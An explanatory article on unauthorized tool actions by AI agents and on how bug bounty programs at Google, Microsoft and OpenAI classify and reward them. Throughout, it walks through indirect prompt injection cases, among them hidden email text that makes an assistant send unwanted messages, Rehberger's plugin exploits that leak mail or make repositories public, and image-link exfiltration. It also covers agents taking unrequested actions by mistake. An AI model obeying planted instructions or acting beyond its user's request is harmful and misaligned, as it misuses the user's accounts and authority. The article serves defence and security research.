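# Unauthorized Tool Actions by AI Agents in Bug Bounty Programs

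## What is an unauthorized tool action by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that pursues its user's goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. For example, an agent can book a flight, while a chatbot can only describe the options. Agents now send email, edit files, buy goods and operate devices using their users' permissions. An agent takes an unauthorized tool action when it uses a person's permissions to make a change in the world that the person neither asked for nor allowed.

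Some companies that build AI agents have bug bounty programs that pay outside researchers for showing how an attacker could cause an unauthorized tool action. A bug bounty program is a standing offer of money for reports of security flaws. These programs were first developed for ordinary software, where it is usually clear what the program should have done, but this is often the hardest thing to determine about an agent.

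### The agent loop

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot send an email by itself, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and most agents work in roughly the same way.

The harness first combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model produces either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. If the model produces a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final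 answer. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

Whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's request. If the tool opens an email, the email's text becomes part of the input for the model's next call. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) point out in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that every pass through the loop is therefore another chance for bad reasoning or malicious data to divert the plan. The harm occurs at the tool call, because that is when the agent uses the access its user has given it.

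### Side effects and text

A model that only writes text can harm people who believe its mistakes, but the text has no other effect until someone acts on it. A tool call can change things directly. An agent can send a message, delete a file or complete a payment, and a later reply does not undo these side effects. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that an attacker who manipulates the prompt of a model with tools gets incorrect actions rather than incorrect text.

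An AI assistant might have access to its user's mailbox, files and online shop account. The user asks it to summarize the morning's unread email. One email, from a stranger, contains white text on a white background with instructions for the assistant to write to the user's landlord and give notice on the flat. When the assistant opens the email, the hidden text becomes part of the model's prompt. The model then outputs a tool call to send the notice to the landlord, and the harness sends it. Some products would ask the user to approve the message first, but this one doesn't, so the user receives the summary without knowing that the assistant has also given notice on the flat.

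Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker with no access to the assistant leaves instructions in content the assistant will later read. OpenAI compares this to phishing, except that the target is an AI instead of a person.

The landlord example is invented, but OpenAI has found a very similar attack on its own product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. OpenAI had trained a language model to search for successful injections, and this model wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

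At what point in such a sequence has an unauthorized action taken place? *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives an exact answer. For a tool call c,

Violation(c) = Execute(c) and not Permitted(c).

A tool call is an unauthorized action only if it reaches the software that runs the tools and neither the user's request nor the legitimate steps taken so far authorized it. An agent has not yet violated anything if it only reads the hidden text, drafts a plan to write to the landlord, or proposes the message and a safeguard blocks it.

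This definition still lets agents use what they read. If a user says "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice", the agent can only learn the file's name from the search results. Those results might also contain a line asking for a second copy to go to an outside address. The agent needs the file name to do what the user asked, but sending the second copy would go beyond the request. But a user who tells an agent to look through the inbox and do whatever is needed has permitted some actions, and it is not obvious which ones. OpenAI advises against requests that broad because they make it easier for hidden content to steer the agent.

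Some unauthorized actions happen without an attacker. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* uses the name "rogue actions" for operations that depart from the user's intent, including those caused by the model's mistakes.

### Actions and leaks

Google lists the disclosure of sensitive data as a separate risk, and either can occur without the other. The notice to the landlord reveals no secret, but sending it does harm. An attacker can also extract data without visibly changing the user's accounts. Díaz and colleagues describe a case in which the agent's reply includes a link to an image, with private data in the link's address. When the application tries to display the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack, in which an agent looks up a nonexistent web address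 containing the stolen word.

A single tool call can also do both kinds of harm. OpenAI describes a hypothetical planted email that makes an agent forward the user's tax documents to the attacker. The forwarded email is both a message the user never wanted sent and a leak. Leaks were for a long time the more familiar of the two harms. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, called them the most common prompt injection risk he had seen demonstrated.

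### The confused deputy

People who work in security recognised the landlord problem quickly because they had seen similar problems before. The oldest comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

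Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler ran with authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. As a remedy, he favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

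The mailbox assistant fits this pattern fairly well. It is allowed to send the user's mail and the stranger is not, but the mail system checks only the assistant's permission. However, the assistant misuses its own user's authority, whereas Hardy's compiler used Tymshare's authority to carry out a customer's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases closer to Hardy's, such as an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks a company agent that does have access for everybody's salary. Under that narrower usage, the notice to the landlord is not a confused deputy attack, because the user was always free to send one and the problem is that somebody else gave the order.

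The comparison fails more seriously when it comes to fixing the problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which pass the field's contents to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that text includes both the user's request and the stranger's email.

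Developers label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, Bolin explains, each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. Training a model to respect these labels makes an injection less likely to work but does not rule it out. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk developers can reduce but not remove. Google acknowledges that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, but it also asks developers whether their agent can clearly tell trusted input from untrusted input. Willison objected that this question implies a solution that does not exist.

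Hardy's separation may still be possible outside the model. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would save the flat, but it would also prevent much of what people want an email assistant to do. The system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* is less restrictive. It lets the agent read anything, but checks calls that have real effects against the user's request before they run. No more than 0.63% of attacks succeeded in its four main test settings. However, the checks rely on judgments about meaning, which can be wrong, so they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

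### Cross-site request forgery

The other related problem is cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a web attack in which a hostile page or email makes a logged-in person's browser submit a request that the person never intended. OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page from a web security foundation, gives the example of Alice, who is logged in to her bank. Maria sends her an email containing an invisible image whose address is a request to the bank to transfer $100,000 to Maria. When Alice's browser tries to load the image, it sends that request and automatically attaches her session cookie, which identifies her as logged in. The bank's server cannot distinguish this request from a transfer that Alice wanted. In 2013, Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues linked CSRF to Hardy's work, describing it as an attack that turns browsers into confused deputies.

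Trail of Bits found the same structure in browsers with built-in agents. Instructions on one site led the agent to act on another site where the user was logged in, and the browser attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests just as it would to the user's own. CSRF is also a useful precedent for bounties, because security people have long accepted that an unwanted change is a vulnerability even when no data escapes. The response to a forged request goes to the victim, so the attacker usually learns nothing and instead aims for a change such as a transfer or a new password.

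However, an attacker can do more with an agent than with a forged request. To forge a request, Maria has to know the exact form of the bank's transfer command. Someone attacking an agent can state a goal in plain language and let the agent work out the steps. The agent can also read the page that comes back and send its contents elsewhere, which a forged request cannot do.

The standard defences against CSRF do not carry over to agents either. A site can put a secret, unpredictable token in each of its forms and reject any request without it. It can also mark its cookies so that browsers withhold them from requests that start on another site. IETF's *Cookies* (2025), a draft internet standard, calls the strict setting of this a robust defence. Maria's forged request fails the token test because she cannot see the token. But an agent opens the real page, gets the form with the token inside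 and submits it, so the request is authentic from the server's side, as The Hacker News (2026) observes.

Trail of Bits proposes a restriction modelled on the browser rule that stops websites from reading each other's data. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content has entered the conversation. While the list contains one site, the agent could send requests only to that site, and once a second is added, it could send none. This restriction does not depend on the model's judgment. It would do little for the user with the landlord if the assistant worked through a webmail page, because the stranger's email and the "send" button belong to the same site.

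### How a bug bounty works

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes its scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. Scope also protects researchers, since programs generally promise not to take legal action against people who test within the rules. The researcher looks for a flaw, normally using their own accounts, and sends the company a private report with the steps to reproduce it. For the mailbox assistant, the report might include the email planted in a test inbox, the exact request the "user" typed and a recording of the assistant sending the message.

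Next, the company's staff or contractors triage the report. They try to reproduce the flaw and decide whether it is valid, in scope and new, since most programs pay only the first person to report a flaw. They then rate its severity, based on what an attacker could achieve and what conditions the attack would require. The reward usually depends on the severity, and the researcher can often publish the finding once the company has fixed the flaw or an agreed period has passed.

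The first step of triage is harder with agents because their behavior can vary between attempts. A forged bank transfer works every time until the bank fixes its site, but an agent given the same email and request twice may follow the hidden text and write to the landlord once, then ignore the text the next time.

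## How did vendors come to treat an agent's actions as security impact?

In early 2023, a typical attack on a language model made it write something its maker did not want, and it was not obvious that this was a security flaw. Researchers then showed that text on a web page could make a chatbot use its user's accounts. Over the next three years, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their bounty rules to focus on how a model's misbehavior affected someone rather than on whether the model had misbehaved.

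### The plugin demonstrations of 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They built a chat application on OpenAI's models that could search the web, read and send email, look through an address book and store notes. When an email containing the attacker's instructions arrived, the model read the address book and forwarded the email to the user's contacts, where it could take over the next assistant that opened it. The tools were mock-ups that returned prepared content, so no real email was sent. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, but there the hijacked chatbot caused harm through conversation, by coaxing the user into revealing a name or following a link. The paper showed that a model would use tools on an attacker's orders, but nobody had yet shown this happening on real accounts.

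That spring, ChatGPT gained plugins, add-ons that connected it to outside services and so gave attackers a possible route to users' real accounts. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs at Embrace The Red, found that a web page could make ChatGPT call a plugin its user had not asked for. *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) gives a mild first example, in which text on a page made ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin. Rehberger called the attack "cross plugin request forgery", after the web attack CSRF, and warned that it would also work on a plugin that could spend money.

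In May 2023 he moved on to a plugin from Zapier, a service that connects to people's email, files and workplace chat. In the attack described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, the victim asks ChatGPT to read a web page. Instructions on the page tell it to find the latest email, summarize it in 20 words, add the summary to a web address and open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker's server. They also tell ChatGPT not to ask for permission, because it sometimes did in testing. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen. Zapier then added a confirmation step that required authentication. A simple link in the chat would not have been enough, since an attacker could tell ChatGPT to open that too.

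The Zapier attack leaked an email but didn't change the victim's accounts. Rehberger's next target was Chat with Code, a plugin that could change a user's account at GitHub, where programmers store their code. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a malicious web page makes ChatGPT switch all of the user's private code repositories to public. Other plugins probably had the same problem. Of the 445 approved plugins Rehberger counted, 51 used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a person's account at another. He sampled a few and found more vulnerable ones.

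OpenAI did not yet handle these as flaws in ChatGPT. When Rehberger reported in April 2023 that ChatGPT would leak a conversation through an image link, the company told him that this was a feature and that it planned no changes. He contacted OpenAI about the plugin problems at least four times and got little response. OpenAI did add a rule against plugins that took actions without asking the user to confirm, which left plugin developers mostly responsible for preventing attacks.

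Chat with Code was in the store even though it broke that rule. A Reddit user then complained that a conversation had posted an issue to GitHub "by itself", apparently by accident. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI withdrew the plugin a few hours after the complaint reached the front page of Hacker News. OpenAI cited the missing confirmation, which applied equally to the accident and to Rehberger's attack.

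### Abuse risks and vulnerabilities

Since about 2016, Google had been paying for reports of problems that were not quite vulnerabilities, so it already had a way to handle reports like Rehberger's. Brown and Henson (2018), in *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse*, formally invited reports of ways around the company's defences against abuse, fraud and spam. Their examples included bypassing account recovery on a large scale and obtaining items from Google without paying.

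Google's *What is an abuse risk?* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is a product feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Abuse risks are often "inherent to product features". For example, a social network might let people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. A spammer could upload millions of contacts and build a database from the results. The feature is working correctly, and removing it would hurt other users, so the sensible response is to limit how many contacts a person can look up.

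An assistant that sends a message because of instructions in a stranger's email is similar to the contact search. Its user wants it to read and send email, and no single line of code is wrong. That makes it understandable that Google put its first criteria for AI reports in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which then paid from $100 to $13,337 depending on how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do.

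Google's triage staff still had to classify each report as a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue, and a report about an agent could plausibly be any of the three. Google counts an abuse risk as significant only if the attack can be scaled up or affects privacy, and it excludes one-off cases. A forged notice to one landlord looks like a one-off, although an attacker could send the same email to thousands of people. Some agent flaws are also ordinary bugs, such as a programming error that stops a confirmation prompt from appearing.

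### The criteria of October 2023

Google's AI criteria, published on 26 October 2023, covered actions (Google, 2023). Under the first entry, Google accepts any injection that victims cannot see and that would "change the state of the victim's account" or of anything else they own. Under another, it accepts injections into tools whose output is used to make decisions that directly affect victims.

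Under the same criteria, Google would accept a hidden trigger planted in a model, or an attack through its training data, only if someone used the model's output to change a victim's account or data. It excluded factual mistakes, as well as jailbreaks, in which a person talks a model into ignoring its content rules, when they only produced bad text in that person's own session. Google drew on exercises by its AI red team, the staff who attack the company's systems to test them. It did not mention the plugin demonstrations, so it is unclear how much Rehberger's work influenced the wording.

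Microsoft had started its own AI bounty two weeks earlier, on 12 October, with rules that were further from the idea of an unauthorized action. They relied on a severity scale the company had introduced in August. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) defines "command injection" as inserting instructions that make the model "deviate from its intended behavior". The test was what the model did, so adding irrelevant text to a prompt did not qualify, but making the model perform a completely different task did.

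Microsoft considered the effect on other people only at the next step, when it rated the severity. A manipulated answer that only the attacker could see was out of scope, while one that other users saw, or that fed into decisions affecting them, was rated higher.

The bounty covered Bing's AI features and paid up to $15,000. BetaNews' *Security researchers can pocket financial rewards* (2023) lists the results Microsoft wanted reported: changing Bing's chat behavior for other users, breaking the protections around its memory of conversations, getting around its session limits, and revealing its internal prompts. The list did not include actions on a user's account. Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* (2023) notes that the program repeated the exclusion for content shown only to the attacker.

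### From misbehavior to its effects

Microsoft dropped the list on 26 November 2024, according to the revision history on its bounty page, and referred researchers to its severity classification instead. It has rewritten that classification since the first version of August 2023. The current version defines prompt injection as inserting instructions that lead to unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The highest rating, Critical, goes to attacks that let someone steal another user's data or "perform privileged actions on behalf of another user" without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating falls to Important.

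Actions and leaks now rank equally, and a model that behaves strangely without causing either no longer receives one of the top two ratings. In 2023 Microsoft invited researchers to reveal Bing's prompts, but the newer classification does not count extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a vulnerability. Its entry on prompt injection cites Greshake and colleagues and Rehberger, which is the clearest documentary link between the 2023 demonstrations and a vendor's rules.

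Vendors have good practical reasons to judge a report by its effects. Language models constantly make mistakes without an attacker, so a program that paid for every departure from intended behavior would have no natural limit on payouts. Most of those mistakes also can't be fixed with a single patch. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) asks people to report bad content through the feedback buttons inside Google's products because these record details, such as the model version, that staff need when they retrain the model. A jailbreak in a user's own session usually affects only that user.

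If an attacker makes someone else's assistant send a message, triage staff can identify a victim and check the result. They can compare it with the results of flaws they already know how to rate, such as a forged bank transfer, without deciding how the model should have interpreted the prompt. But they still need to know what the user had allowed, which is easy when the instruction came from hidden text in a stranger's email and much harder when the only instructions came from the user.

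### "Rogue actions"

Google called unauthorized actions "rogue actions" in a May 2025 agent security paper by Díaz, Kern and Olive, who defined them as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating agent behaviors". The paper is a guide for people who build agents, and the researchers describe their approach in the abstract as an "aspirational framework", so it set no rules for bounties.

Only some of the paper's examples involve an attacker. In one, a malicious email tricks an agent into leaking its user's data. In another, the user asks the agent to "email Mike about the project update" and it sends confidential information to the wrong Mike. An agent might misunderstand a button or a form on a complicated website and buy something by accident. Díaz and colleagues add that the possible damage grows with the agent's tools and permissions, whatever the cause.

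The definition joins its three adjectives with "or", so any one of them is enough, and they cover different cases. If a user tells an agent to delete a folder and regrets it the next day, the deletion was harmful but intended. An agent that books an aisle seat instead of a window seat does something unintended but hardly harmful. If a company forbids its agents to email outsiders, an email to an outsider breaks that policy even when an employee asked for it. Rogue actions and data disclosure also overlap, since the stolen data and the email to the wrong Mike are both leaks.

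The self-assessment mentioned earlier, part of Google's public Secure AI Framework guidance, has a narrower definition. It covers any operation "not aligned with the user's intent", whether the cause is an injection or "a model hallucination or reasoning error". The user's intent is the only test, so the regretted deletion and the forbidden email do not count. The wrong seat still counts because the definition does not require harm.

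Including accidents makes sense in advice for builders, because many safeguards work the same way whether the cause is an attack or an accident. Díaz and colleagues describe a "policy engine", ordinary software outside the model that checks each action before it runs. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to approve purchases between $100 and $500. That would stop an order for a $600 phone whether an attacker caused it or the agent misread a button. A bounty program has the separate task of deciding what to pay for, and Google's program later used the term more narrowly.

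A month after the paper's release, Shostack reviewed it in *Google’s approach to AI Agents* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He found it useful but thought its use of "alignment" was confusing. Díaz and colleagues use the word to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match the user's intent, but it can also refer to the intent of the company that built the agent, or of another company that put it into a product. Shostack asked whose interests Google's Gemini model would be aligned with if Expedia used it to buy him a ticket. Google DeepMind has elsewhere tied alignment to human values and the goals of society, and misalignment to the intent of the developer. Shostack also wanted a clearer account of which safeguards Google would provide and which it expected from its customers.

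He did not object to the term "rogue actions", but the framework's definition of it has the same problem. A travel company might instruct its booking agent to prefer flights that earn the company more. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight and the agent books a more expensive one, the agent has taken a rogue action by the framework's definition, but the company would consider it to be working as designed. This ambiguity matters less in a bounty program that deals with attacks. When the instruction comes from a stranger's hidden text, the customer, the travel company and Google would all agree that no legitimate party wanted the result.

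### From a definition to a reward

Google announced a dedicated reward program for AI flaws on 6 October 2025, the same day it extended the Secure AI Framework to agents. Kotsovinos and Flynn moved AI reports out of the abuse program and into a single set of rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* adds that one panel would judge every report and pay the highest reward available under either the abuse or security table. Researchers therefore no longer earned less when an attack looked more like the misuse of a feature than a loophole.

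The top category combines the new name with the old wording. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* calls it "rogue actions", while SecurityWeek describes it as attacks that modify a victim's account or data, much as Google's 2023 criteria did. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections as out of scope, which seems to contradict this. Google probably pays for the harm an injection causes, but not for an injection that only changes what the model writes. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, describes the program as covering "rogue actions impacting user security caused by indirect prompt injection". The wrong Mike example is a rogue action in the framework but does not fit that description.

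Chrome followed in December 2025, after Google previewed an agent inside the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that breach the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News (2025) lists injections that "carry out rogue actions without confirmation" as qualifying, so whether an agent's action counts in Chrome also depends on whether the user had a chance to refuse it.

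OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security program. OpenAI (2026) pays when an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and trick it into "performing a harmful action" or leaking sensitive information. The program accepts such reports even if they do not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability. Google had merged its reward tables, but OpenAI kept the two programs separate and lets staff move reports between them. Another entry in the new program, which does not mention an attacker, covers any other potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent if the harm is plausible and material.

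## Which agent actions do current bounty rules reward, and how much do they pay?

As of late 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay researchers who show that an attacker can make someone else's agent act against that person's wishes. Google offers the most, with base rewards of up to $20,000, while a similar attack on a Microsoft or OpenAI product would usually earn no more than about $8,000. Part of the gap comes from how each company classifies the flaw. Even within one company, the reward for making an agent send an unwanted message can be several times higher under one classification than another.

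### Google's product tiers

Google's AI program accepts a report only if interaction with a generative AI system is "an integral part" of the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An email that hijacks Gemini qualifies because the attack works only if the model reads it. A programming mistake that exposed people's mail to any visitor would presumably belong in one of Google's other programs, even if a researcher found it while using Gemini.

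The reward then depends on which product the attack hits and what it achieves. Google sorts its products into three tiers, according to SecurityWeek. The flagship tier covers the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier covers the non-core Workspace applications, AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models) and Jules (a programming agent). Most other Google products with AI features are in the "other" tier.

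An attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Gmail, and $15,000 in a standard one, such as Jules. Stealing sensitive data can earn up to $15,000 in both of those tiers and $10,000 in the "other" tier, so the maximum for an unwanted action is higher than for data theft in Gmail but not in Jules. Expert Insights lists a maximum of $5,000 for less serious problems, such as stealing a model or making phishing easier.

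Some of Google's remaining categories could also involve a tool call. Google pays for attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, turn on server-side features without authorization, or lock someone out of a service for a long time. For example, hidden text in an email might make an assistant save a false instruction in its long-term memory. Nothing visible would happen at first, but the assistant could follow the instruction for months.

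Google's bounty programme covers changes that compromise a person's security and also changes that "do something undesirable", according to *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, an article from the German technology news site heise. One of Google's examples starts with a manipulated calendar entry. The notice to the landlord fits the second category more easily than the first. Nobody has broken into the mailbox or changed a password, so it would be hard to describe the user's account as less secure, but the user certainly didn't want the message sent.

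Press reports give the maximum reward in Google's program as either $20,000 or $30,000. The lower figure is the highest base reward, and the higher one includes multipliers, which can add up to 50% to the reward for a top-rated action. Infosecurity Magazine says Google uses the same multipliers in its other programs, and Expert Insights describes them as bonuses for exceptional reports.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

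SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine report that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside Google's program. Taken literally, this exclusion would rule out almost everything in the top category, because hidden instructions are the usual way to make someone else's agent misbehave.

Google's explanation for the exclusion resolves most of the contradiction. The company said that a reward program was not the right format for "content-related issues". An injection that makes Gemini write a rude summary is a content issue, while one that makes Gemini send an email affects the victim's account. Hidden injections that change an account still qualify for rewards, heise reports. Google's Chrome team also names indirect prompt injection as the entry point for the attacks it will pay for.

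A researcher who shows only that a web page can make Gemini talk like a pirate will probably earn nothing, but Google may pay $20,000 if the same technique makes Gemini delete the user's calendar. Google also requires researchers to verify their own reports and explain in plain language which threat they demonstrate, so a report that leads with the deleted calendar has a better chance than one that leads with the wording of the injection.

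The exclusion of alignment issues is harder to interpret, but it probably rules out most cases where no attacker is involved and the agent misjudges what its user wanted.

### Chrome's separate reward

Chrome has a separate reward for attacks on the browser's agent, also worth up to $20,000. According to The Hacker News, it covers rogue actions taken without confirmation, attacks that take sensitive data without giving the user "an effective opportunity" to approve it, and attacks that bypass a safeguard that should have stopped them. An attack can apparently qualify because it bypassed a safeguard, whereas Google's main AI program pays according to what happens to the victim.

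A browser agent reads pages from all over the web, so an attacker has many places to leave instructions. Parker mentions malicious sites, content from other companies embedded in a legitimate page, and text written by ordinary users, such as product reviews. An attacker who wanted to reach the landlord through Chrome wouldn't need the victim's email address. Instructions in a kettle review might be enough if the victim's agent read them while logged in to webmail.

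Google changed Chrome's other rewards in 2026, after researchers using AI tools began submitting far more reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory safety bug, a common programming error in browsers, fell to $500, and that some rewards are now a tenth of what they were. The article mentions no change to the rewards for attacks on the agent, so the $20,000 maximum announced in December 2025 probably still applies.

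If so, a rogue action can earn up to 40 times the base reward for a memory bug. Google pays far more for the most valuable browser attack, up to $250,000 for a full-chain exploit, in which a researcher combines several bugs to get from a web page to control of the machine. That exploit can give the attacker much more than one forged message, and it usually takes expert work to build, whereas an injection can be a paragraph of English. The difference in price therefore doesn't show that Google considers unauthorized actions unimportant.

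### Microsoft's labels

Microsoft has no separate category for unauthorized actions, but its severity classification gives a high rating to prompt injections that let an attacker "perform privileged actions on behalf of another user". Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, an ongoing program for the consumer version of its AI assistant, bases rewards on severity, the type of vulnerability and the quality of the report.

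Microsoft files prompt injection under "inference manipulation", which Microsoft defines as manipulating a model's response to an individual request without modifying the model. The standing program pays these maximum amounts for high-quality reports:

| Type of vulnerability | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
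| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Cross-site request forgery | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Inference manipulation pays the same as CSRF, the older web attack it resembles. Both pay much less than improper access control (failing to check who may do what) or code injection (getting a system to run the attacker's program), even at the same severity.

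The same emailed notice to the landlord could fall under more than one of these labels, depending on why the attack worked. If the only fault is that the model followed a stranger's text, the flaw is inference manipulation, and the ceiling for a critical flaw is $8,000. If the software behind the assistant also failed to check whether it was allowed to send mail for this user, the flaw looks like improper access control, and the ceiling rises to $20,000. If the hidden text got the attacker's own code running on Microsoft's servers, and that code sent the message, the ceiling would be $30,000.

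Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a submission qualifies, so a researcher has good reason to keep investigating after the first successful injection. This could also help Microsoft, because its engineers can permanently fix a missing permission check, whereas no known patch completely prevents a model from following text it shouldn't. The arrangement makes less sense for victims, because a reward for preventing harm would not normally depend on which component failed.

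The same difference appeared in the bounty Microsoft ran on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of the assistant, between 17 February and 18 March 2026. It was open to researchers taking part in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event. The products included Copilot in Outlook, Teams and Word, so the bounty could apply to an assistant that reads a stranger's email and then sends one. It paid at most $8,000 for a critical inference manipulation flaw, compared with $20,000 for improper access control and $30,000 for code injection. Unlike the standing program, it paid nothing for moderate flaws, and its maximum for information disclosure was $8,000 instead of $12,000.

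Report quality can affect the payment more than the label does. In the standing program, a critical inference manipulation flaw earns $8,000 with a high-quality report and $2,000 with a low-quality one. A low-quality report of a critical access control flaw earns $6,000, less than a high-quality report of an injection. Microsoft also reserves the right to pay more than the table allows, so a remarkable attack on an agent could earn more.

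### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has entries for hijacked agents and for other potentially harmful agent actions. A third entry covers an OpenAI agent that performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website "at scale", which might include opening thousands of accounts. The notice to the landlord belongs under the hijacking entry, where OpenAI names its browser and ChatGPT Agent among the products.

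These entries cover many tools. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can look for abuse in Codex, Operator and the Atlas browser, as well as in connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as a user's mail. OpenAI also accepts reports of flaws in integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to reach outside tools, if an attacker could use the flaws to cause material harm. In 2023, OpenAI left plugin developers largely responsible for such flaws.

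OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for flaws in its agentic products, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. SecurityWeek gives the same figure for severe problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently.

OpenAI's security program, which handles conventional vulnerabilities, raised its rewards in November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the midpoint of the reward range for findings rated medium or above has more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the developer platform can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a high-quality report and for the researcher's record with the program. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet paid for, and topped up awards from the previous 30 days.

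Pogorelec reports no matching increase for safety reports, so their maximum is probably still $7,500. OpenAI's choice of program therefore matters more, since a critical flaw in ChatGPT may pay four times as much in the security program, even without bonuses. Staff can move reports between the two programs. If an email tricks the model into sending the notice, the report probably stays in the safety program. If the email triggers a programming error that makes ChatGPT skip an approval step, the researcher can reasonably argue that the flaw is a conventional vulnerability. OpenAI already directs people to the security program when a flaw lets users reach data or functions beyond their permissions.

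OpenAI may also reward problems that fit none of its categories, if they create a direct path to user harm and the company can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is hard to meet for agent problems such as a general tendency to follow persuasive text, which has no obvious fix, unlike a missing approval step.

### The price of a notice to the landlord

The table shows how much each program would pay for the same attack, assuming the assistant can read and send the user's mail, the stranger's email reliably triggers the attack, and the product never asks for approval.

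| Where the assistant runs | Likely classification | Most it could earn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Gmail | Change to a victim's account or data, flagship tier | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| The agent in Chrome, using webmail | Rogue action without confirmation | $20,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot, with no action by the victim | Critical inference manipulation | $8,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot, if the victim has to click | Important inference manipulation | $4,000 |
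| An OpenAI agent, such as the one in Atlas | Hijacking by an attacker's text | $7,500 |

Each amount is a maximum, and the companies' staff could disagree about this case. Google's staff would have to accept that sending an email changes the victim's account or data. It does add a message to the "sent" folder, and the consequence is certainly undesirable, but a panel might find a forged message less serious than, say, an assistant that deletes a year of mail.

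Microsoft's classification is hard to apply because it does not define "privileged". Sending mail is an ordinary use of a mailbox, and is privileged only in the sense that a stranger has no right to send mail as the user. That reading fits the rest of the phrase, "on behalf of another user", and without it many of the most damaging things an agent can do would not count as privileged.

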